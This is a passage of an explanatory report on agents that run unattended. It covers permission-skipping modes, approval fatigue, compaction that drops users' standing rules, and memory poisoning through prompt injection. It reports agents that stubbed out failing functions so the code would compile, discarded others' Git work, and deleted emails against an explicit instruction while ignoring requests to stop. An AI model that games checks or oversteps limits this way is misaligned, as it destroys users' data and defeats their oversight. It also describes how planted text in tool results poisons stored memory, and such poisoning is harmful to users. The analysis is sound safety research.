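Fresh starts save $72 without caching but less than $3 with it, even though each session in this example has to write its files to the cache again. If every fresh agent needed eight extra steps to find its way around the code, the two methods would cost about the same. Today the better argument for fresh starts is that a shorter context may lead to fewer mistakes.

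Caching helps only while the provider keeps the processed text. A loop that makes a call every few seconds benefits a lot, but one that runs twice an hour may cost the full price each time.

### OpenClaw and scheduled runs

A person has to start AutoGPT or Ralph. OpenClaw, a free personal assistant by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, can also start runs on a schedule. Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and it has had its present name since January 2026. Users message it through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord, and it can message them there too.

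Each message starts a run. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes how the harness receives the message, assembles the context, calls the model, runs its tools and saves the record. A run ends once the harness has confirmed that a final reply reached the conversation. If the tools have finished but the model has written no answer, the harness can call it once more with the tools switched off. If a tool has failed and no retry has succeeded, the harness uses this last call to instruct the model to report the failure and not to claim that the task is complete.

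In early versions, the scheduled runs were called heartbeats. According to OpenClaw's documentation from the spring of 2026, the harness ran the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic accounts. The harness prompted the model to follow a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which might include a check for urgent emails. If nothing needed attention, the model replied "HEARTBEAT_OK" and the harness discarded the reply without showing it to the user.

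The developers have since turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs that users can edit or delete. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that a new installation gets one job, "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes when the agent is idle. A check can still finish without sending a message.

The agent can use quiet runs for more than checking for news. OpenClaw's template instructions list tasks it may do without asking, including organising its memory files, updating documentation, and committing and pushing its own changes to a code repository.

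OpenClaw stores its memory in text files, and OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026) warns that the model "remembers" only what gets written to disk. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts, preferences and decisions, and the agent also keeps a file of notes for each day. According to OpenClaw's *Memory Overview*, the harness automatically loads today's and yesterday's notes, and the model can find older ones with a tool that combines embedding and keyword search.

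The file in which the agent records a fact affects how long the harness keeps loading it. Suppose Mia's mother mentions the blood test on Monday and the agent records it only in that day's notes. The harness loads those notes on Monday and Tuesday. From Wednesday on, the model will know about the test only if it searches for it. If the agent had recorded it in MEMORY.md, the harness would load it at the start of every private chat.

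Scheduled runs use tokens even when nothing happens. A check every 30 minutes means 48 runs a day. OpenClaw's documentation estimates that a run with the full conversation history reads about 100,000 tokens. That is 4.8 million tokens a day, which cost about $38 at $8 per million without caching. Starting each check in a fresh session cuts this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per run, or at most about $2 a day. The model then doesn't see the recent conversation, so the checklist and memory files need to contain whatever the check depends on.

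### How long agents now run

Some agent projects in 2026 have lasted for days, usually with many agents working in parallel. Osmani describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding software, in which hundreds of agents worked on a web browser. Planner agents divided up the work, worker agents wrote the code, and a judge agent assessed whether the project had reached its goal. In a week the agents produced more than a million lines of code in over 1,000 files, though those figures don't show how well the browser works.

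The port of Bun is much better evidence of finished work. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he reports that agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

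Sumner first spent three hours with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At its peak, the project had about 64 agents working at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

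None of the first draft worked. The agents then worked through the compiler's roughly 16,000 error messages as a list of tasks, and did the same with the failing tests. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once the whole test suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code.

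The bill was about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The agents read 72 billion cached tokens and 5.9 billion uncached ones, so 92% of their input came from the cache. Anthropic's cached rate for Fable 5.2 is $0.20 per million tokens, half of OpenAI's, so those 72 billion tokens would now cost $14,400. They would cost $576,000 without caching, at $8 per million.

The task suited a loop unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests, which make more than a million checks on some platforms, did not depend on the programming language. Even so, Sumner counted 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it. In one, the agents had put a line of code inside a check that runs only in debug builds, so Rust removed the line from release builds. The old and new code looked almost identical, and the debug build worked. Sumner's team has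 fixed all 19.

Sumner also supervised the agents closely, reading their output for most of the 11 days and changing the workflows when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a folder began running Git commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work, and he had the workflow changed to forbid those commands. Later, when he wanted all the code to compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

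## Warnings against unattended running, and why people do it anyway

AutoGPT's user guide marks its section on continuous mode, which runs without approval, with a skull and a warning sign. The developers write that the mode "is NOT recommended", because it may run forever or carry out actions the user would not usually authorise. Directly below the warning they give the command that switches it on:

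```
./autogpt.sh --continuous
```

By default, AutoGPT can reach only the files in its own workspace folder. In the guide, the developers also advise against lifting that limit unless the program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do any damage. Anthropic similarly tells Claude Code users when the risk is acceptable.

### Permission switches in later tools

Claude Code was designed to ask before it changed a file or ran a command. A flag called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` turns off all these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that skipping permissions can have destructive results, and advises against it outside isolated environments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats Full Access mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the equivalent setting. Users often call such settings "YOLO mode", after "you only live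 once".

Users can get much the same effect without the flag. They can click "don't ask again" when the agent tries to run a shell command, or write a rule that lets it run any Python script, including one that deletes files. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

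In August 2026 Anthropic replaced user approval of actions with an automatic check as the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people hand to an agent, the greater the risk to people. It ranks systems on five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

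The paper examines how rising autonomy affects 14 values. Mitchell and her colleagues find that both benefits and risks grow for efficiency and assistance, and that risks grow for safety, security and privacy. Steps that look safe on their own can combine to cause harm. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code can create security holes its developers did not foresee.

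They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good argument for a human check before an irreversible act, but much weaker support for approving each of the hundreds of small steps in a coding session.

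Mitchell and her colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents, which they define as those able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. An assistant that checks email every half hour with a fixed set of tools falls outside the definition of full autonomy, even if nobody is watching. A coding agent with permission prompts turned off and full access to someone's laptop probably falls within it. The same agent in a sealed sandbox arguably does not, because the sandbox is a predefined constraint. The paper reviews product descriptions and earlier research, so it gives reasons to expect more harm at higher levels of autonomy but does not estimate how much more.

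### What official bodies advise

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that an agent's failures can do more harm than a chatbot's because people have fewer chances to intervene. The amount of harm depends partly on how important the systems the agent can reach are and what it has permission to do there. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, was blunter at a discussion of the findings, saying that more autonomous AI "means less oversight", according to *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

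Government agencies have given more direct advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It says a person should approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

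This still allows unattended work. The agencies describe agents as systems meant to run without continuous human intervention, and their advice concerns what an agent may access while it runs. In follow-up guidance in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests monitoring agents live, recording what they do, and having a way to stop them. The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security standards mature. Many people who turn off permission prompts put efficiency first.

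### The case for letting agents run

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps overnight and 300 of them need approval. At 20 seconds each, the approvals would take a person 100 minutes. If the first request appears just after she goes to bed, the agent does nothing until morning. Anthropic makes this argument about its own product, saying that frequent prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Its customer Nuro now has agents run research overnight and leave finished code changes for people to review in the morning.

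Anthropic also reports that business customers who use its automatic check submit about 25% more code changes. That figure may overstate the benefit, because teams that adopted the feature may already have been more productive. The company also earns more money when agents run longer.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), by researchers who don't sell a coding agent, makes a related argument about attention. In its example, a reviewer who gets five requests can read each one carefully, but one who gets 300 is tired by the end and likely to approve a malicious action buried among routine ones. On this view, asking about every action can be less safe than asking about a few important ones.

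Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) opposes rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

Automated tests can also do some checking better than people. When Sumner's agents moved Bun to Rust, their code had to pass a test suite with a million or more checks, which no reviewer could have matched. But tests examine the finished program, and would not show that an agent had uploaded a password while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore recommends that teams review an agent's actions separately from its code.

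Sandboxing is a stronger argument for running an agent unattended, where the task allows it. If an agent translating a program in a sandbox ruins its copy of the code, the developer can throw the copy away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring and any need for network access breaks the isolation. An assistant that answers email needs network access, so it can't work in an isolated sandbox.

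### Approval fatigue

People who repeatedly see the same kind of prompt tend to stop reading it, which is known as approval fatigue. In its article on building auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

An approval rate alone can't show whether people are careless. Suppose users refuse 30 of 1,000 requests, for an approval rate of 97%. If exactly those 30 were harmful, the users reviewed perfectly. If 200 were harmful, including those 30, the users missed 85% of the harmful requests. Most requests in a coding session are probably routine, and even a careful person would approve them.

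Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read some requests closely. But people can also reject a plan because they would rather do the work differently, and a plan may give them more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding experiment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

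The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they may have been less careful than developers with their own projects at risk. That makes 13.6% a doubtful estimate for ordinary work. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were low from the start. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

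Even an alert reviewer may not have enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the broader point that a reviewer may need information that isn't in the action itself. A request to email a spreadsheet looks harmless unless the reviewer remembers that the agent copied customers' addresses into it ten steps earlier.

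Attackers could exploit this weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Whether supervision wears people down

Two of the researchers who called for human control in 2025 have since argued that it often fails in practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails.

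Some evidence of this comes from medicine. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it for diagnosis. Evidence about agents is thinner, and Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on studies of chatbots and older kinds of automation.

The paper also describes how tired supervisors could affect the models. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a careless approval counts as much as a considered one. Training on these approvals could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and does not show that it has happened.

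One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They recommend changing how people supervise rather than ending supervision, for example by enforcing breaks, reviewing related actions in one batch, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers still notice them.

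### How people use automatic approval

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, found that people review fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

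Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, but in a different way. That is plausible, but someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users can interrupt only while present, so these figures are weak evidence about overnight runs.

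The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 45 minutes, a threshold that had been under 25 minutes in the autumn. It rose steadily, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. These figures cover only interactive sessions with one company's product, and they predate the current models.

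Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other developers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude made these estimates and sometimes counted a person as involved when none was, so the true shares are probably lower. People therefore seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot.

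Damage reports show that automatic approval can lead to damage, but not how often it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them (28%) the user had allowed actions without prompts. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, which is a similar share, so the count alone doesn't show that automatic approval makes damage more likely. The comparison is rough because the reports also cover other tools. According to the paper, users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

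### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that tired people miss things. Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action may be safer without its automatic check, and recommends doing so for high-stakes infrastructure. The sides disagree largely about how many people review that carefully, and for how long. The experiment with paid testers suggests that few do, at least when the project isn't their own. Mitchell and her co-authors want to help people supervise better, while Anthropic has moved most routine decisions to software.

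The two sides also give different weight to harm to others. AutoGPT's developers tell users to run continuous mode at their own risk, which is reasonable if the worst outcome is a ruined folder on the user's own computer. But turning off the prompts often exposes other people too. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. That customer had not agreed to any risk. Similarly, if Mia's mother lets an agent order the party food without checking, she puts Mia at risk of eating cashews.

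The agent at the gym could not reverse what it had done. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That supports letting most actions through, but a run of 1,000 actions that matched the average would include eight that nobody could undo. Claude also judged each action on its own, so the estimate can miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, a deleted file can be restored from a backup unless the agent has already deleted the backup.

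People also can't undo actions they don't know about. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions. Even with a good record, someone who leaves an agent unattended may discover a mistake too late to undo it. If an agent publishes a private file overnight, its owner can take the file down in the morning, but other people may already have copied it.

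## How standing instructions get lost and false memories get in

People often give an agent a rule before leaving it to run alone, such as "do not delete anything until I approve". This is a standing constraint, meaning it should govern every later step. In many harnesses it exists only as text in the context window. On a long run, the harness eventually replaces that text with a summary, and if the summary omits the rule, the agent continues without it.

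An agent may also store a sentence from a web page or an email in its memory as if it were a fact about the user, and act on it for weeks.

### What compaction does to a rule

Compaction begins when the context is nearly full. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as

ℓ(Hₜ) ≥ α × L

Here Hₜ is the history up to turn t, ℓ(Hₜ) is its length in tokens, L is the size of the context window, and α is the fraction of the window at which the harness starts compaction. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually start compaction when the window is 90% to 95% full.

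The harness then adds a request for a summary to the end of the history and sends it all to a model, usually the one doing the task. Under Anthropic's default prompt, the summary should include anything that would help the model continue, including the state of the work, the next steps and what it has learned. OpenClaw's prompt has fixed headings for the model to fill in, including one for constraints and preferences.

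Finally, the harness replaces the history in the context with the summary. The system prompt, which contains the product's own instructions, normally stays. A full record may remain on disk, but it enters the context only if the model opens the file.

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens shrank to summaries of between about 350 and 860 tokens, and histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries of similar length. Such a summary has room for a ten-token rule, which would take up at most 3% of it, but the model has to pick those ten tokens out of a history of 100,000.

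Suppose Mia's mother asks an agent to organise the birthday party and adds, "Don't book anything until I've seen the price." The agent spends 200 steps reading about venues and caterers. Nearly every step relates to the party, so the agent can recover the goal from any part of the history, but the rule appears only once. Obeying the rule leaves no trace, because an agent waiting for permission to book looks the same as one that hasn't got round to booking. The history might then be summarised as "Goal: party for 12 on Saturday. Done: compared five venues. Next: book the best one." The agent can continue the task from this summary, but it will break the rule because the summary leaves it out.

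Salle and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results. A model writing a summary focuses on the information needed to continue the task, and the task can be continued without the rules, though not correctly. This is a hypothesis, but it fits what happens to different kinds of instruction in their data.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case is from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been using OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks. It suggested which emails to archive or delete and waited for her decision. She then asked it to check her real inbox too, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

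The agent began removing emails without asking. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot. One command in it has the comment "Nuclear option" and moves every email from before 15 February to the trash unless it is on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down the processes there.

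The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, and the story became exaggerated as it spread. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by March, a speaker at a technology congress in Barcelona was saying the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

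Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. That is plausible, but nobody else has confirmed it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her, and TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says its reporters could not independently verify what happened. Yue had some doubts herself. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files beforehand, and wondered whether she had missed one.

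A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop, since her messages were new. Readers told her that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a built-in command, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. None of her messages in the screenshot consisted of that word alone.

Wang and colleagues tested her explanation by building a similar situation. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked an agent to go through them and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. When its context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's prompt. A script then sent a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletion.

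In 20 runs up to the point of compaction, the agent deleted nothing. Each run then had five continuations, each with a different message. In 30 of these 100 continuations, the agent deleted emails without approval. The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of the 30.

The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 continuations whose summary still contained the rule (8%), and in 28 of the 75 whose summary didn't (37%). The sample is smaller than it looks because each summary was used for five continuations, and an agent could mistake "Keep going" for permission. Still, the experiment shows that compaction can produce the behaviour Yue described, though not that it did so in her case.

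### How often rules disappear

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues took 15 rules, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and put each one at the start of 50 long histories of each of three kinds: ordinary chats, runs by an agent with tools, and long research runs. This gave 750 cases for each combination of compaction method and type of history. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the new context still stated the rule. Its judgments matched a person's in all 50 cases checked.

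On average, 17% of the rules survived, but the results ranged from 0% to 98%. The two methods that don't write a summary lost nearly every rule. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes less important words. The four setups that used open-weight models to write summaries kept 9% on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% in a smaller test with 300 cases per type and histories of 220,000 tokens. With OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 98% of the rules in research runs but only 7% in chats.

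The chats were an unusually hard test because each one joined about 128 separate conversations. It was somewhat reasonable for a summariser to treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer relevant. But the 100,000-token research runs were continuous, and the open-weight models kept at most 20% of the rules in those runs.

Compaction was only part of the problem. The researchers also asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it. With the full history in its context, including the rule, it chose correctly 59% to 71% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% with no rule. When they put the rule directly after a summary, it chose correctly at least 93% of the time. For this model, at least, a rule at the start of 100,000 tokens had lost much of its effect before any compaction.

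Salle and colleagues used stronger models and real tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The first message contains three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to provide constraints that should persist, but on average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

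Losses build up from one summary to the next, as in the summarization drift that Du describes, and a rule that drops out does not come back. The first compaction kept 69% of the rules, and 36% were left after ten. If every compaction had kept each remaining rule with the same 69% probability, only about 2% (0.69¹⁰) would have been left. One likely reason for the difference is that a rule becomes easier to keep once it is in a short summary.

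The number of rules missing from a summary also varied by model, averaging 2.73 of the three for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4, and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often when the threshold was low, so the averages for late compactions probably reflect its summaries more than the other models'.

Little of this was visible in the agents' scores. Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents' work was in files they could reread to check their progress, but the rules were only in the context. A developer who judged a compaction method by task scores alone would not notice that the rules were gone.

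Agents can break rules they still have, and they don't always break the ones they lose. Some agents cheated on ProgramBench, but they started before the first compaction, so losing rules can't have made them start.

### Which rules disappear first

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. Of the 269 constraints that users stated before a compaction, 81% were still in the next summary. That is far better than 17%, but many of these constraints described the product itself, such as a button the user wanted, and summaries lost only 6% of those. They lost 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch. A summary can therefore read well and still omit the instructions meant to restrain the agent.

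Rules that apply only to one organisation are especially easily lost. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models nine tasks. Each task had a rule near the start, a long stretch of routine work, and then a request that would break the rule. With the rule in the context, the models never broke it in 189 trials. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials.

Five of the rules were company policies, such as sending email only to addresses inside the company or spending no more than $100 without approval. Violations of these rose from 0% to 50%. The other four covered actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number, and violations rose by only 6 percentage points. Training still discourages violations of the second kind of rule when the text is gone, but a model couldn't have learned from training that Yue wanted to approve each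 deletion.

Chen's harness made unusually short summaries, which probably raised the violation rate. With a 300-word limit, the summaries kept 88% of the rules and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, they kept 23% and the violation rate was 28%.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. In a smaller test, Chen had each of three models continue from the others' summaries. The agents broke company rules in 7% to 13% of trials when GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. GLM-5.1 itself broke the rules in 53% of trials when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summaries. A developer who saves money by having a different model write the summaries could therefore make a careful agent less safe.

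A rule's position also affects whether it survives compaction. In agent runs, one of the setups tested by Wang and colleagues kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. They think late rules survive more often because they are closer to the request for a summary, which comes at the end. Opening a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised the share that survived from 24% to 38% in the same setup. Repeating a rule also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

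None of these experiments used the flagship models of late 2026, which may write better summaries. Those models' million-token windows also make compaction less frequent, but an agent that runs for days will still fill such a window many times.

### Putting the rule back

The simplest remedy is to ask the summariser for the rules. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every user constraint that should govern future responses. This helped, but most rules still disappeared. The alternatives keep the rules outside the summary and add them back afterwards:

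| Remedy | Without it | With it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the summariser to keep every rule | 1–3% of rules kept | 25–38% | Wang and colleagues |
| Have a separate model collect the rules | 1–12% of rules kept | 90–95% | Wang and colleagues |
| Restate the rule once after compaction | Deletions in 30 of 100 runs | 13 of 100 runs | Wang and colleagues |
| Reinsert the rule after every compaction | 30% of trials broke the rule | 0% | Chen |

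The separate model in the second row is small, with 9 billion weights. It checks each user message as it arrives for instructions that should last beyond the current request, and adds any it finds to a list. The harness attaches this list to every summary, so the main model never has to search a long history for them. With the list attached, gpt-oss-120b chose the action that followed the rule 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summaries alone. The small model took at most 13 seconds to read the user's messages in a 100,000-token history.

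Real instructions may be harder to collect. The standard wording in these tests began "For the rest of this session", which makes a rule easy to recognise, but Yue's message had no such phrase. The model also did worst on rules about actions, the kind she gave, although it still caught 88% of them. The published design describes adding rules to the list but not removing them, so a harness would also need a way to drop rules the user withdraws.

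Chen tested a harness that already had the rule and so didn't need to find it. Reinserting the rule word for word took about 47 tokens each time, and none of the seven models then broke it. The models didn't become too cautious either. In a separate test, they completed 99% of permitted actions with the reinserted rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history.

The remaining 13 deletions in the mailbox experiment show that a reminder isn't always enough. In one case the agent wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time, and went on to delete eight emails. Chen's agents had one request and one action to choose, while the mailbox agent could go on for hundreds of steps after a single reminder and could make a mistake at any of them. Its model is also weaker than most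 of Chen's. Restating a rule makes a mistake less likely, but the agent can still call the delete function.

After the incident, Yue's agent apologised and saved her rule in MEMORY.md, the file in which OpenClaw keeps lasting facts. That should help because the file stays on disk when the harness compacts the conversation, but the harness has to load the file again after every compaction to put the rule back into the context. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 45 points when the rule had entered the conversation as a memory entry, compared with 50 points when the user had stated it. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved.

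### How one false entry affects later sessions

A memory store can also contain text that should not be there, some of it saved by accident. If Mia's mother asks an assistant to summarise another parent's email, and the email says "my daughter can eat cashews", a poorly designed memory system might save this as a fact about Mia.

Other people can also cause such errors on purpose. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. This can happen because the user's request, the web page and the product's instructions all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably tell which parts have authority. Memory poisoning means putting false or hostile text into an agent's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. The text may be an instruction or a false statement that looks like an ordinary fact.

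Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write the update step U of the memory cycle as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

At the end of session t, the step combines the previous memory with τₜ, the record of that session. The record includes the user's request, the agent's actions, everything its tools returned and its final reply.

Because the record includes what the tools returned, a stranger's email is part of the material for the update. Substituting the equation into itself shows how long that email can matter:

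M₃ = U(U(U(M₀, τ₁), τ₂), τ₃)

Memory after session 3 is still calculated partly from session 1, and the same would be true after session 300. Unless an update removes the false entry, every later session can retrieve it. Without stored memory, an agent that follows a false emailed instruction to send invoices to an outside address might leak one invoice. If it saves the instruction as a user preference, it may send every future invoice there, long after the email has left the context.

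The entry can also produce copies. If an agent retrieves the false preference and acts on it, the record of that session shows the user's invoices going to the outside address. The next memory update may save this as a separate fact. Deleting the original entry then leaves a copy that looks like independent evidence that the preference is real.

### What the poisoning tests found

Yang and colleagues measured these effects in five memory systems. In the basic test, an agent worked through an average of about nine tasks, each in a new session. The researchers planted text in one tool result in the first session, then checked, without intervening again, whether the text influenced any later session. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026.

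| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions that acted on it | Runs with at least one such session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

All five systems were vulnerable. With A-MEM, the agent acted on the text in the first session in 25% of runs and in a later session in 46%. So in at least a fifth of runs, the text took effect only in a later session, and someone who checked the first session would have found nothing wrong.

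In the A-MEM runs where the text had any later effect, it influenced about 3.5 sessions on average. With Letta, it had an effect in fewer runs but influenced about seven sessions in each. It probably influenced more sessions with Letta because Letta always keeps a block of core memory in the model's input, including any entry that gets into that block.

Copies of the planted text were common too. Between 18% and 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the text retrieved it from entries that were clean or did not exist when the first session ended. Many of these sessions also retrieved the original entry.

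The results differ because the systems store and return text differently. Mem0 extracts short facts and discards the rest, which kept the planted text out of its store in 39% of runs but also lost genuine information in the earlier memory tests. A-MEM kept much more of the genuine evidence in those tests, but it also kept the planted text in these. Graphiti nearly always stored the planted text, but the agent saw it less often because Graphiti's search returns short statements about relationships instead of the full record.

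A fuller memory offered some protection. When the store already held about 48 ordinary conversations, the planted text had to compete with much more material. Later sessions retrieved it less often in all five systems and acted on it in at most 5.3% of cases. This suggests that people who have just set up an assistant are more exposed than those who have used one for years.

### Useful memory and safe memory

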